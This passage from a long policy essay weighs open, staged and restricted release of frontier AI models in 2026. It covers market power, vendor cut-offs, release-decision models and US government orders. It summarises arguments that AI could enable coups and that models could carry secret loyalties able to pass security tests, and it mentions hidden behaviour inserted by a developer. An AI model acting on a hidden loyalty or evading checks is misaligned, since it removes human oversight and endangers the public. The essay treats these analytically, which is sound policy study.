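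How long the delay would be in biology is also unclear. AISI warns against applying its cybersecurity estimates to other abilities. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions much more often than American models, but CAISI measured how often the models answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

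## How restricted access concentrates power

While a restriction lasts, the seller's chosen buyers can use abilities that nobody else can buy. They can use that time to repair their own software, but also to win customers from firms that have to wait. The seller can threaten to cut off a buyer that depends on it, or it can keep its best model for itself. If a model is capable enough, the few people who control it might even use it to take political power.

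### Partners that get the best tools first

Suppose two security firms compete for the same customers and only one can use a restricted model. That firm finds more flaws per hour of work, so it can offer a better service at a lower price and take some of its rival's customers. It spends the extra revenue on staff and computing. By the time the rival gets the model, the first firm has more customers and months of practice using it.

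How much this matters depends mainly on the length of the wait. In an invented case, the rival starts with 100 customers and loses 5% of those it has left every month:

| Length of the wait | Customers the rival has left |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 90 |
| 6 months | 74 |
| 24 months | 29 |

A firm could probably recover from a two-month wait, but a two-year wait might put it out of business.

For most work, the wait for access in 2026 was short. Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on April 7 and began selling Fable 5 to the public nine weeks later. The wait was longer for security work. Security firms that Anthropic had not invited could not apply for Mythos until October, although some could get a comparable model from OpenAI in the meantime.

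Glasswing's published results give the number of flaws that partners found, but they don't show whether partners took business from firms outside the program. The market-power argument is therefore still a plausible prediction, not a measured effect.

### Cutting off a customer

When a company builds its product on someone else's model, the supplier gains power over the company. Once customers expect the product to keep working the same way, the company may have to accept whatever terms the supplier sets.

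The coding tool Cursor lets developers choose among models from several AI companies. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on August 28, 2026, that it would stop supplying models to Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. Until then, Cursor could keep the OpenAI models it already had, but it would get no new ones, including the upcoming GPT-6 Astra. The contract between the two companies gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership.

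In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow its terms of service. Twitter, which Elon Musk bought and which is now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Musk had also admitted under oath that the AI company xAI, another part of SpaceX, had violated OpenAI's terms.

These are reasonable grounds for distrust, but OpenAI also had a commercial motive. xAI develops rival models, and Cursor competes with OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Outsiders can't tell how much each motive contributed, and OpenAI didn't need anyone's approval to act on either.

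Cursor had substitutes, so the cut-off did not threaten its survival. Tunguz puts OpenAI's share of Cursor's traffic at about 5%, and Anthropic increased its supply to Cursor the same day. Cursor also already offered Grok 4.5, a model it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). A supplier has more power over a company that has built its product around one model. Salesforce, for example, has made Claude the default in its customer-management software and in Slack. A customer that relies on a restricted capability may find no equivalent for sale.

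A seller can also make its service worse without cutting anyone off. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards sent requests to a weaker model if they looked like attempts at distillation. Anthropic told users about other diversions but not these. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic apologized and made the diversions visible two days after the launch (Stimson Center, *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, 2026). Hidden limits are harder to escape than open refusals, because customers who don't know about them have no reason to look for a substitute.

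### Keeping the best model in-house

A company can use its best model to help develop the next one. If it sells only older models to everyone else, its lead may grow with each generation. It could also use the private model to enter its customers' markets, and the customers might not know the model exists.

The lead grows only if the private model speeds up the company's research more than rivals' models speed up theirs. Suppose it doubles the company's research speed for six months, so the company does work that would have taken a year. A rival with no such help does six months' worth and falls six months further behind. If the rival's own models let it work 1.5 times as fast, it does nine months' worth and needs only two more months to make up the difference. In 2026 the leading companies were probably closer to the second case, since OpenAI matched much of Mythos Preview's jump in cyber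 ability within the same month.

An AI company can keep its newest models for itself and cover its computing costs by selling older ones, as long as buyers will pay for them. Competition limits this strategy more than computing costs do, because a rival that sells a better model would take the company's customers.

Outsiders would struggle to notice if a company did this. The computer scientists Asawa and Gonzalez observe in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that fewer and fewer people outside the companies understand how the most capable systems work or what they can do. Policymakers therefore depend on the companies for advice on regulating them.

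### Taking power without many people's help

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. Until now, anyone attempting a coup has needed soldiers to obey and officials to carry out orders, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. The argument for how AI could remove this obstacle has four steps:

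1. AI systems become able to do the work of soldiers, officials and analysts.
2. A leader replaces these people with AI systems that obey only the leader.
3. The leader no longer needs the cooperation of people who might refuse.
4. Nobody outside the group has AI good enough to discover the plan or resist it.

Davidson and colleagues also warn that the head of an AI project could build military robots with secret loyalties, which could pass every security test and later take part in a coup. Or a few officials or executives could get exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and cyberattack, and use it to build power before acting openly.

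About 200 organizations had joined Glasswing by June 2026, and OpenAI had a comparable model, so that year's partner programs did not create this kind of exclusive access. AI also cannot yet replace an army or a civil service. The argument is about more capable systems, and it would apply much better if one government or company let only a dozen people use such a system.

Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup, which would restore some of the protection provided by soldiers who refuse orders. But anyone who holds the weights can retrain the model to comply. It would be safer to also require several people to approve any change to the model, so that no single leader could remove its limits.

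### Who was left out in 2026

When Anthropic announced Glasswing, its partners were all American corporations. Leicht writes that cybersecurity start-ups, smaller technology contractors and allied governments were not on the list. The June expansion added members from other countries, but Anthropic still chose each one.

University researchers have had trouble getting access for longer. The computer scientist Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, warns of a "permissioned frontier", where researchers can do the most advanced work only if a few companies let them. Training a frontier model costs billions of dollars, so universities can't build their own. Konwinski thinks restricted access also makes AI less safe, because fewer independent scientists can find the companies' mistakes.

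Konwinski sees the hidden distillation limits as a sign that Anthropic had begun to act as a governor of the technology: "The problem is that they assumed the decision was theirs to make." That criticism applies less well to the basic decision to restrict a dangerous model. Someone had to decide in April whether to release Mythos Preview, and no public body had a settled procedure for making that decision. If Anthropic had released the model, it would also have made a consequential choice for everyone else.

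*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense institute RUSI, focuses on how companies choose their partners. It accepts that there are reasonable arguments for giving different users different levels of access, but asks who sets the levels, whether the criteria are public, and what rejected applicants can do. It also warns that the June suspension showed allied countries that they could lose a frontier model overnight, which may push them to build their own or adopt Chinese open-weight models.

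There are some signs of this. A group of British companies including BAE Systems announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore has built its national AI program on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen. But RUSI also cites Latam-GPT, a Latin American project that Chile's president announced in February, two months before Anthropic restricted Mythos. Countries already had other reasons to want their own models, so restrictions explain only part of the effort to build them.

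The Stimson Center, an American foreign-policy institute, objects that restrictions distract governments from strengthening their defenses. It notes that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. It also fears that restrictions will give lasting control of AI to a few companies and agencies, although it concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

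These objections partly conflict. Stimson expects open models to match Mythos within a year, so it considers restriction futile as a long-term defense. But if they do, no partner can keep its advantage for long either. One answer is that developers restrict each new model in turn, so the same partners could always be one generation ahead. Asawa and Gonzalez similarly argue that weaker open models would not by themselves undo the concentration of power. How much a permanent lag of several months matters depends on the work. A school can teach well with last year's model, but a security firm using it may lose to a competitor with this year's.

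### The case for a head start

The companies' main reply is that a short head start for defenders also protects people who never get the model. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in a widely used operating system, a small clinic that runs it gets the repair in its next update.

This is a good argument for giving early access to companies whose software many people use. It applies less to organizations outside the program that wrote their own software, because no partner will repair it for them. The choice of defenders also depends on who chooses. An American company may think first of the firms that protect American infrastructure, while people in another country might prefer that their own cybersecurity agency get the model.

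Early access can also help attackers. Leicht points out that an intelligence agency might want to use newly discovered flaws against its adversaries before anyone repairs them. Early access protects everyone only if those who have it report and repair the flaws they find.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department

A government is an unusually powerful customer because it can punish a seller that refuses its terms. In 2026 the US Defense Department tried to punish Anthropic in this way. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the dispute in detail.

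The department began using a version of Claude built for national security in March 2025 and awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million that July. In the fall, it told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that surveillance laws were written without AI's capabilities in mind.

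These restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce the restrictions.

On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. If Anthropic refused, the department would treat it as a danger to national security by designating it a supply-chain risk, or might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans.

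Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military. The formal designation followed in early March. It lets the department exclude a supplier that might sabotage the department's systems. The department's 2012 instructions had described this threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile groups.

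The department relied on two laws, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. They have had opposite results:

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law at issue | Section 3252, on military procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | August 27: for Anthropic | September 25: for the department, 2–1 |
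| Main reason | The government illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism | The department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would manipulate Claude |
| Status | Final judgment; designation struck down | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

The California case has reached final judgment (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). The Washington ruling still allows the department to remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still undecided on November 20. Morse expects the full court to grant the request, because that court has reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

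The judges disagreed about the risk Anthropic posed to the department. In California, Judge Rita Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model after the department has installed it. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing work the department considered necessary. Both could be right, because a developer that can't change an installed model could still hide unwanted behavior in the next version. Such hidden behavior would be a form of the secret loyalty that Davidson and colleagues describe.

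But any AI developer could do that. The department conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other models whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect. It said the difference was that it no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press. Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. By mid-April, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, according to news reports that Lin cited.

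The financial harm to Anthropic is hard to measure. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the company told the Washington court it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, in part because it judged the likely harm relatively contained. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly, but nobody knows how much it would have grown without the dispute.

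### Whether a company may refuse its government

The case for letting elected governments decide how AI is used is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. If a military depends on a model, the developer's rules can limit what that military does. According to a defense official, Anthropic once proposed that the Defense Department call the company in real time to request exceptions to its bans. A commander could hardly accept that during a battle. The government's supporters can also argue that Congress and the courts already decide which uses are lawful, and that a private company should not add stricter rules of its own.

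On the other hand, a developer knows its model's weaknesses and has good reason to refuse a use it believes will fail. A refusal can also protect the public from its own government. If AI replaces many of the analysts and soldiers who could refuse an illegal order, the developer may be one of the few parties left that can refuse. Congress can also take years to update a law, and in the meantime the government could lawfully use AI for surveillance that legislators never considered.

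The strength of each case depends on the number of suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other vendors without such objections. If so, Anthropic's refusal limited what the department could buy from Anthropic but didn't give the company a veto over military policy. If one company had a model that no rival could match, its refusal would be much closer to a veto, and the public would have a stronger claim to decide how it used that power.

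When several suppliers are available, the most defensible rule is that a company may refuse the government's demands and the government may buy elsewhere. The Pentagon went much further when it tried to stop every military contractor from dealing with Anthropic. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that the Washington ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. To avoid such punishment, other developers might give up their own restrictions without a public dispute, which would give the government more control over AI than its contracts show.

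### Why selling to everyone doesn't necessarily spread power

Selling a model widely removes selected partners' advantage, but it can increase the seller's power. Customers with hosted access rent a service that the provider can withdraw, as happened to Fable 5's users in June. When many businesses build on the same few models, the providers become what Asawa and Gonzalez call single points of failure. The more widely a model is sold, the more people a single decision, mistake or government order can affect.

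Sales also make it harder for new companies to compete with the largest developers. The revenue pays for computing for the developers' next models. Sellers can also learn which tasks customers pay for, even if they never train on customers' data.

Equal access doesn't give buyers equal benefits either. Suppose two software companies use the same model at the same price. Each search for a serious flaw costs $1,000 and has an independent 1% chance of success:

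| Budget | Searches | Chance of finding at least one flaw |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 10 | About 10% |
| $1 million | 1,000 | Over 99.99% |

The richer company is almost certain to find a flaw, while the poorer one probably won't. But a second million dollars would barely raise the richer company's chance of finding one, so a larger budget's advantage eventually shrinks in a task like this. That advantage lasts longer in work such as drug research or AI development, where a company can keep finding valuable new problems to solve.

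Broad sale can still reduce inequality among buyers. A hospital with no security team may gain more from a $10,000 search than a bank with hundreds of specialists would. But the hospital will depend on its supplier unless it can switch to another or run a model itself.

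## Weighing open, staged and restricted release

People who argue about how to release a dangerous new model usually accept that misuse and concentrated power are both real risks. They disagree about who has to prove that a release is dangerous, and whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model.

### Open unless the risk is unacceptable

*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (Brooks, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if its risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce that risk more cheaply. Brooks accepts that an open model is easier to misuse than an equivalent closed one and may be impossible to withdraw, but argues that a model's refusals are only one safeguard. Banks can also block fraudulent payments, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. If open models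 always stay behind the frontier, Brooks expects "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies must rent their most important tools from a few companies.

Much of this argument depends on the burden of proof. Brooks wants confident evidence of harm before any restriction, as people would expect before restricting electricity or the web. This standard suits harms that society can notice and correct, such as most fraud, but not epidemics, because the convincing evidence might be the epidemic itself, and by then nobody could recall the released weights.

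Brooks also wrote in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". That claim is harder to defend after the jump in hacking ability in 2026. In October, a wave of critical software flaws became public, which some people called "Black October". In response, the AI writer Nathan Lambert reconsidered the danger of open models in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert is still cautious about how much new harm the flaws have caused, and thinks reports of overstretched security teams may show that the system is working.

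The marginal-risk test from Kapoor and colleagues is more precise than a general burden of proof. Applying it in 2024, they found that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws but considerable risk in the creation of fake sexual images of real people. For the first finding, they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers and would invest in using them. A hospital fails to meet these conditions if it can't get a restricted model or has no security team.

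The answer also depends on the baseline. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports Z.ai's own results on ExploitBench, a test of attacks on well-protected software:

| Model | Score | Who could get it in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78.0% | Vetted partners |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | Everyone, after a two-week delay |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | Everyone |

GLM-5.3 added nothing new compared with Mythos 5, but criminals could not buy Mythos 5. For them, the right comparison was Kimi K3, and GLM-5.3 was a large improvement on it.

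Small increases in risk also compound. If each of ten releases makes attackers 10% more successful than they were before it, they end up about 2.6 times as successful as at the start. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same warning about successive open releases.

*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI tested its gpt-oss models, published in 2025, by training them to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even then, the models performed worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and the company's researchers judged the marginal risk small. They nevertheless advised developers to consider absolute risk too, because small increases can add up. A developer could do this by comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with the latest competitor.

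Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method alone can't settle a release decision. It doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of release, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

### Keep the most capable models closed, at least at first

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) that some models will be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially". They think such models may become safe to publish later, as safeguards improve and society prepares.

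Their case rests on a difference between AI models and ordinary software. Publishing a program's code usually helps defenders, because programmers can repair most flaws completely and send the repair to users automatically. A flaw in a model may have no known cause and no complete repair. If a new version removes a dangerous ability, people who want that ability will keep the old version.

This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. If someone uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, programmers can often repair the software flaw quickly, so an open model that finds such flaws could help defenders a great deal. But no one can distribute a similar fix to every person if someone uses a model to make a virus. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion about attack and defense tentative and expect the balance to differ between uses.

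They also argue that developers can provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways. Vetted researchers could retrain a hosted model through a special interface or download it under an agreement, although a downloaded copy might leak. Outside auditors could test the model, and the public could earn rewards for reporting dangerous behavior. OpenAI tried such rewards for ChatGPT and received over 1,500 submissions, but learned of few problems its own testers had not already found.

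A developer can also release increasingly powerful versions as hosted services and watch how people use each one. If it has to add many safeguards along the way, it has good reason not to publish the weights, because users could then remove those safeguards.

These substitutes for openness work better for research than for spreading power. A company can close a research interface whenever it likes. Seger and colleagues warn that a developer who chooses its own auditors could choose lenient ones. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that people who hold a full model will always have an advantage over those who can use only a limited service. By 2026, Seger was calling the prevention of "mass concentration of power" the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). That is compatible with Seger and colleagues' 2023 paper, which opposed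 open release only for the most dangerous models. But preventing concentration of power is also the benefit of openness that a research interface is least able to replace.

Open weights don't fully provide it either. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that they would reduce concentration among the companies that supply chips and computing.

### Defenders first, then everyone

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often give its maker 90 days to fix it before they publish the details. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI models. Selected defenders would get a new model before everyone else.

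Defenders need the head start because they have more to do. An attacker needs only a working attack, while a software maker has to find the flaw, write a repair, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. In a hypothetical case, both sides start work on the same flaw on the same day. Without the new model, an attack takes six weeks, and a repair takes four weeks to prepare and another four for users to install. The model halves all of these times except installation, so the period when users are exposed to the attack grows from two weeks to three.

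| Who has the model | Attack ready | Users protected | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Week 6 | Week 8 | 2 weeks |
| Both sides | Week 3 | Week 6 | 3 weeks |
| Defenders only, for six weeks | Week 6 | Week 6 | None |

Giving the model to both sides leaves users worse off, because it saves the attackers three weeks and the defenders only two. Landolt and colleagues reach a similar result with a mathematical game in which a developer chooses a release date, and an attacker and a defender then compete. Defenders benefit from a lead over attackers, not from improvements that both sides share. Mozilla had such a lead when it used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public could use the model.

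The game has weak points. Landolt and colleagues got the speeds of the two sides from a panel of language models instead of measuring them. They also assumed that attackers stay one generation behind until the developer releases the model, but a real attacker may find a substitute sooner. And a developer that earns more from exclusive access has a reason to keep extending it.

### Whom restriction delays

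Commey includes those substitutes in a mathematical model of release decisions, which separates sophisticated adversaries from opportunists. Adversaries obtain a substitute at a constant rate of S per year, and defenders without access do so at a constant rate of D, so their average waits are 1/S and 1/D years. Commey's baseline sets S at 0.95 and D at 0.70, which gives average waits of about 1.05 years for adversaries and 1.43 years for defenders.

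Access today is worth more than access later. Commey uses a discount rate, r, of 0.35, so a year's delay reduces the value of access by about 30%. Permanent access starting today is worth 1/r, or 2.86. If it starts after a wait of T years, it is worth e^(−rT)/r. Averaging this over all the possible waits gives the value of access under restriction:

value for adversaries = S / (r(S + r))

The formula for defenders is the same, with D in place of S.

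| | Access today | Access under restriction | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversaries | 2.86 | 2.09 | 0.77 |
| Defenders | 2.86 | 1.90 | 0.95 |

The value always rises with the rate, so restriction leaves adversaries with more access than defenders exactly when S is greater than D. At the baseline, defenders lose about a quarter more from restriction than adversaries do.

Release may still be the worse choice, because a sophisticated adversary might do more harm with the model than a defender could prevent, and because opportunists rarely find a substitute on their own. At the baseline rates, 39% of adversaries, 50% of defenders and nearly all opportunists would still have no substitute after one year of restriction. Immediate release would give something new only to people in this position, so it helps opportunists most.

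S can also be smaller than D. In one of Commey's counterexamples, S is 0.2 and D is 1.5. In that case, if the model is equally useful to both groups, releasing it adds 3.7 times as much capability to adversaries as to defenders after a year, because most defenders would have found a substitute by then anyway.

### The chance that a head start works

Commey also calculates how likely a defender-first window is to protect a typical defender. The defender installs protection at a rate m, and the developer releases the model to everyone at time t. The window protects the defender if they finish installing it before the public release and before adversaries find a substitute.

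The chance that the defender finishes within a very short time dx around moment x is m·e^(−mx)·dx. The chance that adversaries still have no substitute at that moment is e^(−Sx). Multiplying the two and adding up the results for every moment from 0 to t gives:

chance of success = m/(m + S) × (1 − e^(−(m + S)t))

The first part is the defender's chance of winning a race with no deadline. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the public release.

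| Length of window | Baseline (m = 2.5, S = 0.95) | Slow defender, fast adversary (m = 0.5, S = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 2% |
| 9 weeks | 33% | 6% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No public release | 72% | 11% |

At the baseline, extending the window helps a lot at first but very little beyond a year. In the other case, even an endless window would usually fail. A developer that wants to help defenders who move slowly would do better to pay for repairs and installation than to extend the window.

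Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 in August lasted only two weeks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that a researcher at Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly delaying weights for safety reasons. It also reports that Z.ai listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects on the day it announced the delay. Two weeks is very little time to repair that many flaws and get the repairs to users. But Axios reported that Z.ai also wanted the time to test and strengthen its own safeguards, a benefit the formula doesn't include.

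### Comparing four policies

Commey then compares four policies, counting the benefits of access, the harm from attacks and a one-time cost for losses that nobody can reverse:

- restricted access without a planned public release
- a defender-first window, followed by open weights with safeguards
- immediate open weights with safeguards
- immediate open weights with minimal restrictions

In the baseline case, a defender-first window of 1.72 years scores −1.07, slightly better than immediate release with safeguards at −1.11. Restricted access scores −1.46, and minimally restricted weights score −1.96. Commey capped the window at two years and warns against treating the best-scoring length as a recommendation.

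Because the baseline values are guesses, Commey repeated the comparison for 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs, then again with wider ranges for each input. The table gives the share of combinations in which each policy came first.

| Policy | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Restricted access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
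| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

With narrower ranges, restricted access won only 7.7% of the time and minimally restricted weights 0.5%.

These shares are not probabilities, because Commey spread the combinations evenly across the chosen ranges, so an unrealistic combination counts as much as a realistic one. Widening the ranges nearly doubled the share for restricted access without any new evidence. The defender-first window won 642 of the main combinations, but 118 of those wins were very small, at less than 0.01.

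The comparison is more useful for finding out which inputs matter. Commey divided the range of each input into quarters and counted how often each policy won in each quarter. For restricted access, the results were:

| Input | Wins in the lowest quarter | Wins in the highest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse by opportunists | 2.5% | 38.2% |
| Adversaries' speed in finding substitutes, relative to defenders' | 25.3% | 12.9% |
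| Wider benefits of release | 31.5% | 6.5% |
| Lasting losses from a controlled system | 25.8% | 12.7% |

In this comparison, the case for restriction depends much more on the amount of opportunistic misuse than on whether foreign governments and organized criminals can get a substitute anyway. Debates about open weights often focus on the second question. Open weights with safeguards depend most on whether having many independent defenders produces more protection. Their share rises from 26.8% to 60.4% as that input goes from its lowest quarter to its highest.

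### Where the calculation falls short

Nobody has measured most of the inputs, as Commey acknowledges. One important guess is that the safeguards on an open model deter 62% of opportunistic misuse. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, give a reason to expect less deterrence. A skilled team can remove the safeguards once and publish the altered model for ordinary users to download. Over time, an open release with safeguards could turn into one with almost none, which was the worst of the four policies at the baseline.

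The calculation also treats access as all or nothing, although many substitutes are only partial. And it assumes that adversaries and defenders find substitutes independently. But when Moonshot or Z.ai publishes weights, both sides can download them the same day. Any advantage then comes from having the hardware and skill to use the model first.

The calculation treats concentrated power more crudely than any other factor. It includes it only as part of each policy's general benefits and as a one-time penalty on restricted access, which the baseline sets to zero. Open weights start with a one-time penalty of 0.38 or 0.52 because nobody can recall them. The baseline therefore counts the harm of an irreversible release but not of irreversible control by a company or government. A larger penalty on restricted access would correct part of this, but a one-time penalty can't represent an advantage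 that grows as a company uses each private model to build the next. The calculation is more useful for comparing security arguments than for deciding how much power a society should let one developer hold.

### What to measure before a release

Commey lists six quantities that a developer or reviewer would need to estimate:

1. how long sophisticated attackers would take to get an adequate substitute by any route
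2. how long different kinds of defenders would take, and what it would cost them
3. how long defenders need to turn access into working protection
4. how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do
5. how much protection a larger group of defenders would add
6. how often safeguards block legitimate security work, and how long it takes to get permission

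To cover concentration of power, a reviewer should add an estimate of how many customers would have no good alternative if the seller withdrew the model or changed its terms. Commey also recommends reviewing the release decision when someone publishes comparable weights, when the cost of running models falls sharply, or when promised protections haven't been put in place.

For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend testing the most dangerous version that a well-funded team could make by altering the model, not just the version the developer plans to publish. They recommend publishing a model openly if even its altered versions pose an acceptable risk, using staged or vetted access for riskier models, and suspending the release of the most dangerous ones. Z.ai helped write this framework and sells open-weight models, so it has an interest in where the risk limits are set. The framework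 is still stricter about open models than closed ones, because a developer can't add safeguards after publication.

Tse and colleagues also make the release decision depend on how well a society can withstand attacks. That criterion is hard to apply to a published model, because its files can cross borders. A country with good defenses may be ready for a model that could do great damage in a country without them, and publication gives the model to attackers in both.

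### Why software and biology may need different policies

Suppose attackers in cybersecurity wait an average of five months for a comparable open model, which is within the range the UK AI Security Institute measured in July. S is then 2.4, and a one-year window has about a 51% chance of success if defenders work at Commey's baseline speed. This is only a rough guide, because the measured lag between models isn't the same as an attacker's wait. But it supports a short head start for organizations that maintain widely used software, with help for those that install patches slowly, followed by broader access.

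In biology, protection takes much longer. If it takes five years on average, m is 0.2. With S at 0.95, even a window of unlimited length has only a 17% chance of success. The case for restriction therefore depends mostly on the risk that the delay itself avoids, and it weakens if the people most able to make a virus can already get an equivalent model.

A developer may also be able to publish a model without its most dangerous biological knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that removing hazardous material from the training data is among the most durable protections. In recent studies, models trained this way resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge much better than models patched after training, and they did no worse at unrelated tasks. But a user can still give such a model dangerous documents, and researchers don't yet know exactly which training material produces which abilities.

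Removing hacking ability is probably harder, because it overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 by training it more on tasks such as coding and finding flaws. On its *GLM-5.3* page, the company writes that the model's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". A developer might therefore give defenders a head start before publishing a model with strong coding skills, but leave out the biological knowledge or restrict access to a version that has it.

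## How governments decide who may receive a model

A government may still change a developer's release plan. According to Semafor, the Trump administration began by removing Biden-era rules on safety reviews of frontier models. It changed course in spring 2026, after Anthropic warned that Mythos could find software flaws that hackers might exploit. By early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, assess their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reported the same day that the White House was considering an executive order. Officials were also writing guidance that would let agencies use Anthropic's new models even though the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain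 risk.

### The voluntary review

President Trump signed the order on June 2. The full text, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes a voluntary review with three parts:

1. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
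2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
3. The developer and the government can choose "trusted partners" together, who then get the model early.

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, describes the 30-day government review as coming before public release. Under the order, it comes before release to the trusted partners, so the public could wait much longer. Anthropic began selling Fable 5 to the public nine weeks after it released Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, to partners. A full review before the partner release would have brought the total to about 13 weeks.

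The tests cover only hacking ability. A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although the case for delaying a release is often stronger in biology than in software.

The administration said it wanted to strengthen cybersecurity and protect American technology from theft without burdening companies with regulation. The order also directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. If the department does this well, government involvement could widen access for small defenders that companies tend to overlook.

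The order does not authorize mandatory licensing, and it gives nobody a right they could enforce in court. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) described it as voluntary in form but noted that it set up a substantial system for reviewing models before release.

### The export-control order

Ten days later, on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a mandatory government order to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

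*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the government's restrictions on these models the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Customers of a hosted model never receive its weights, so the government was treating use of a service as an export. Anthropic complied by switching off both models worldwide.

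The directive cited national security. Officials had grown more worried that hackers could use models like Mythos against critical computer networks, as the Associated Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported. David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 recklessly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

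Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects to both the decision and how the government made it. The company argued that the reported bypass of its safeguards was narrow, and that if every such bypass led to a recall, no developer could launch a new model. It complained that the government's letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

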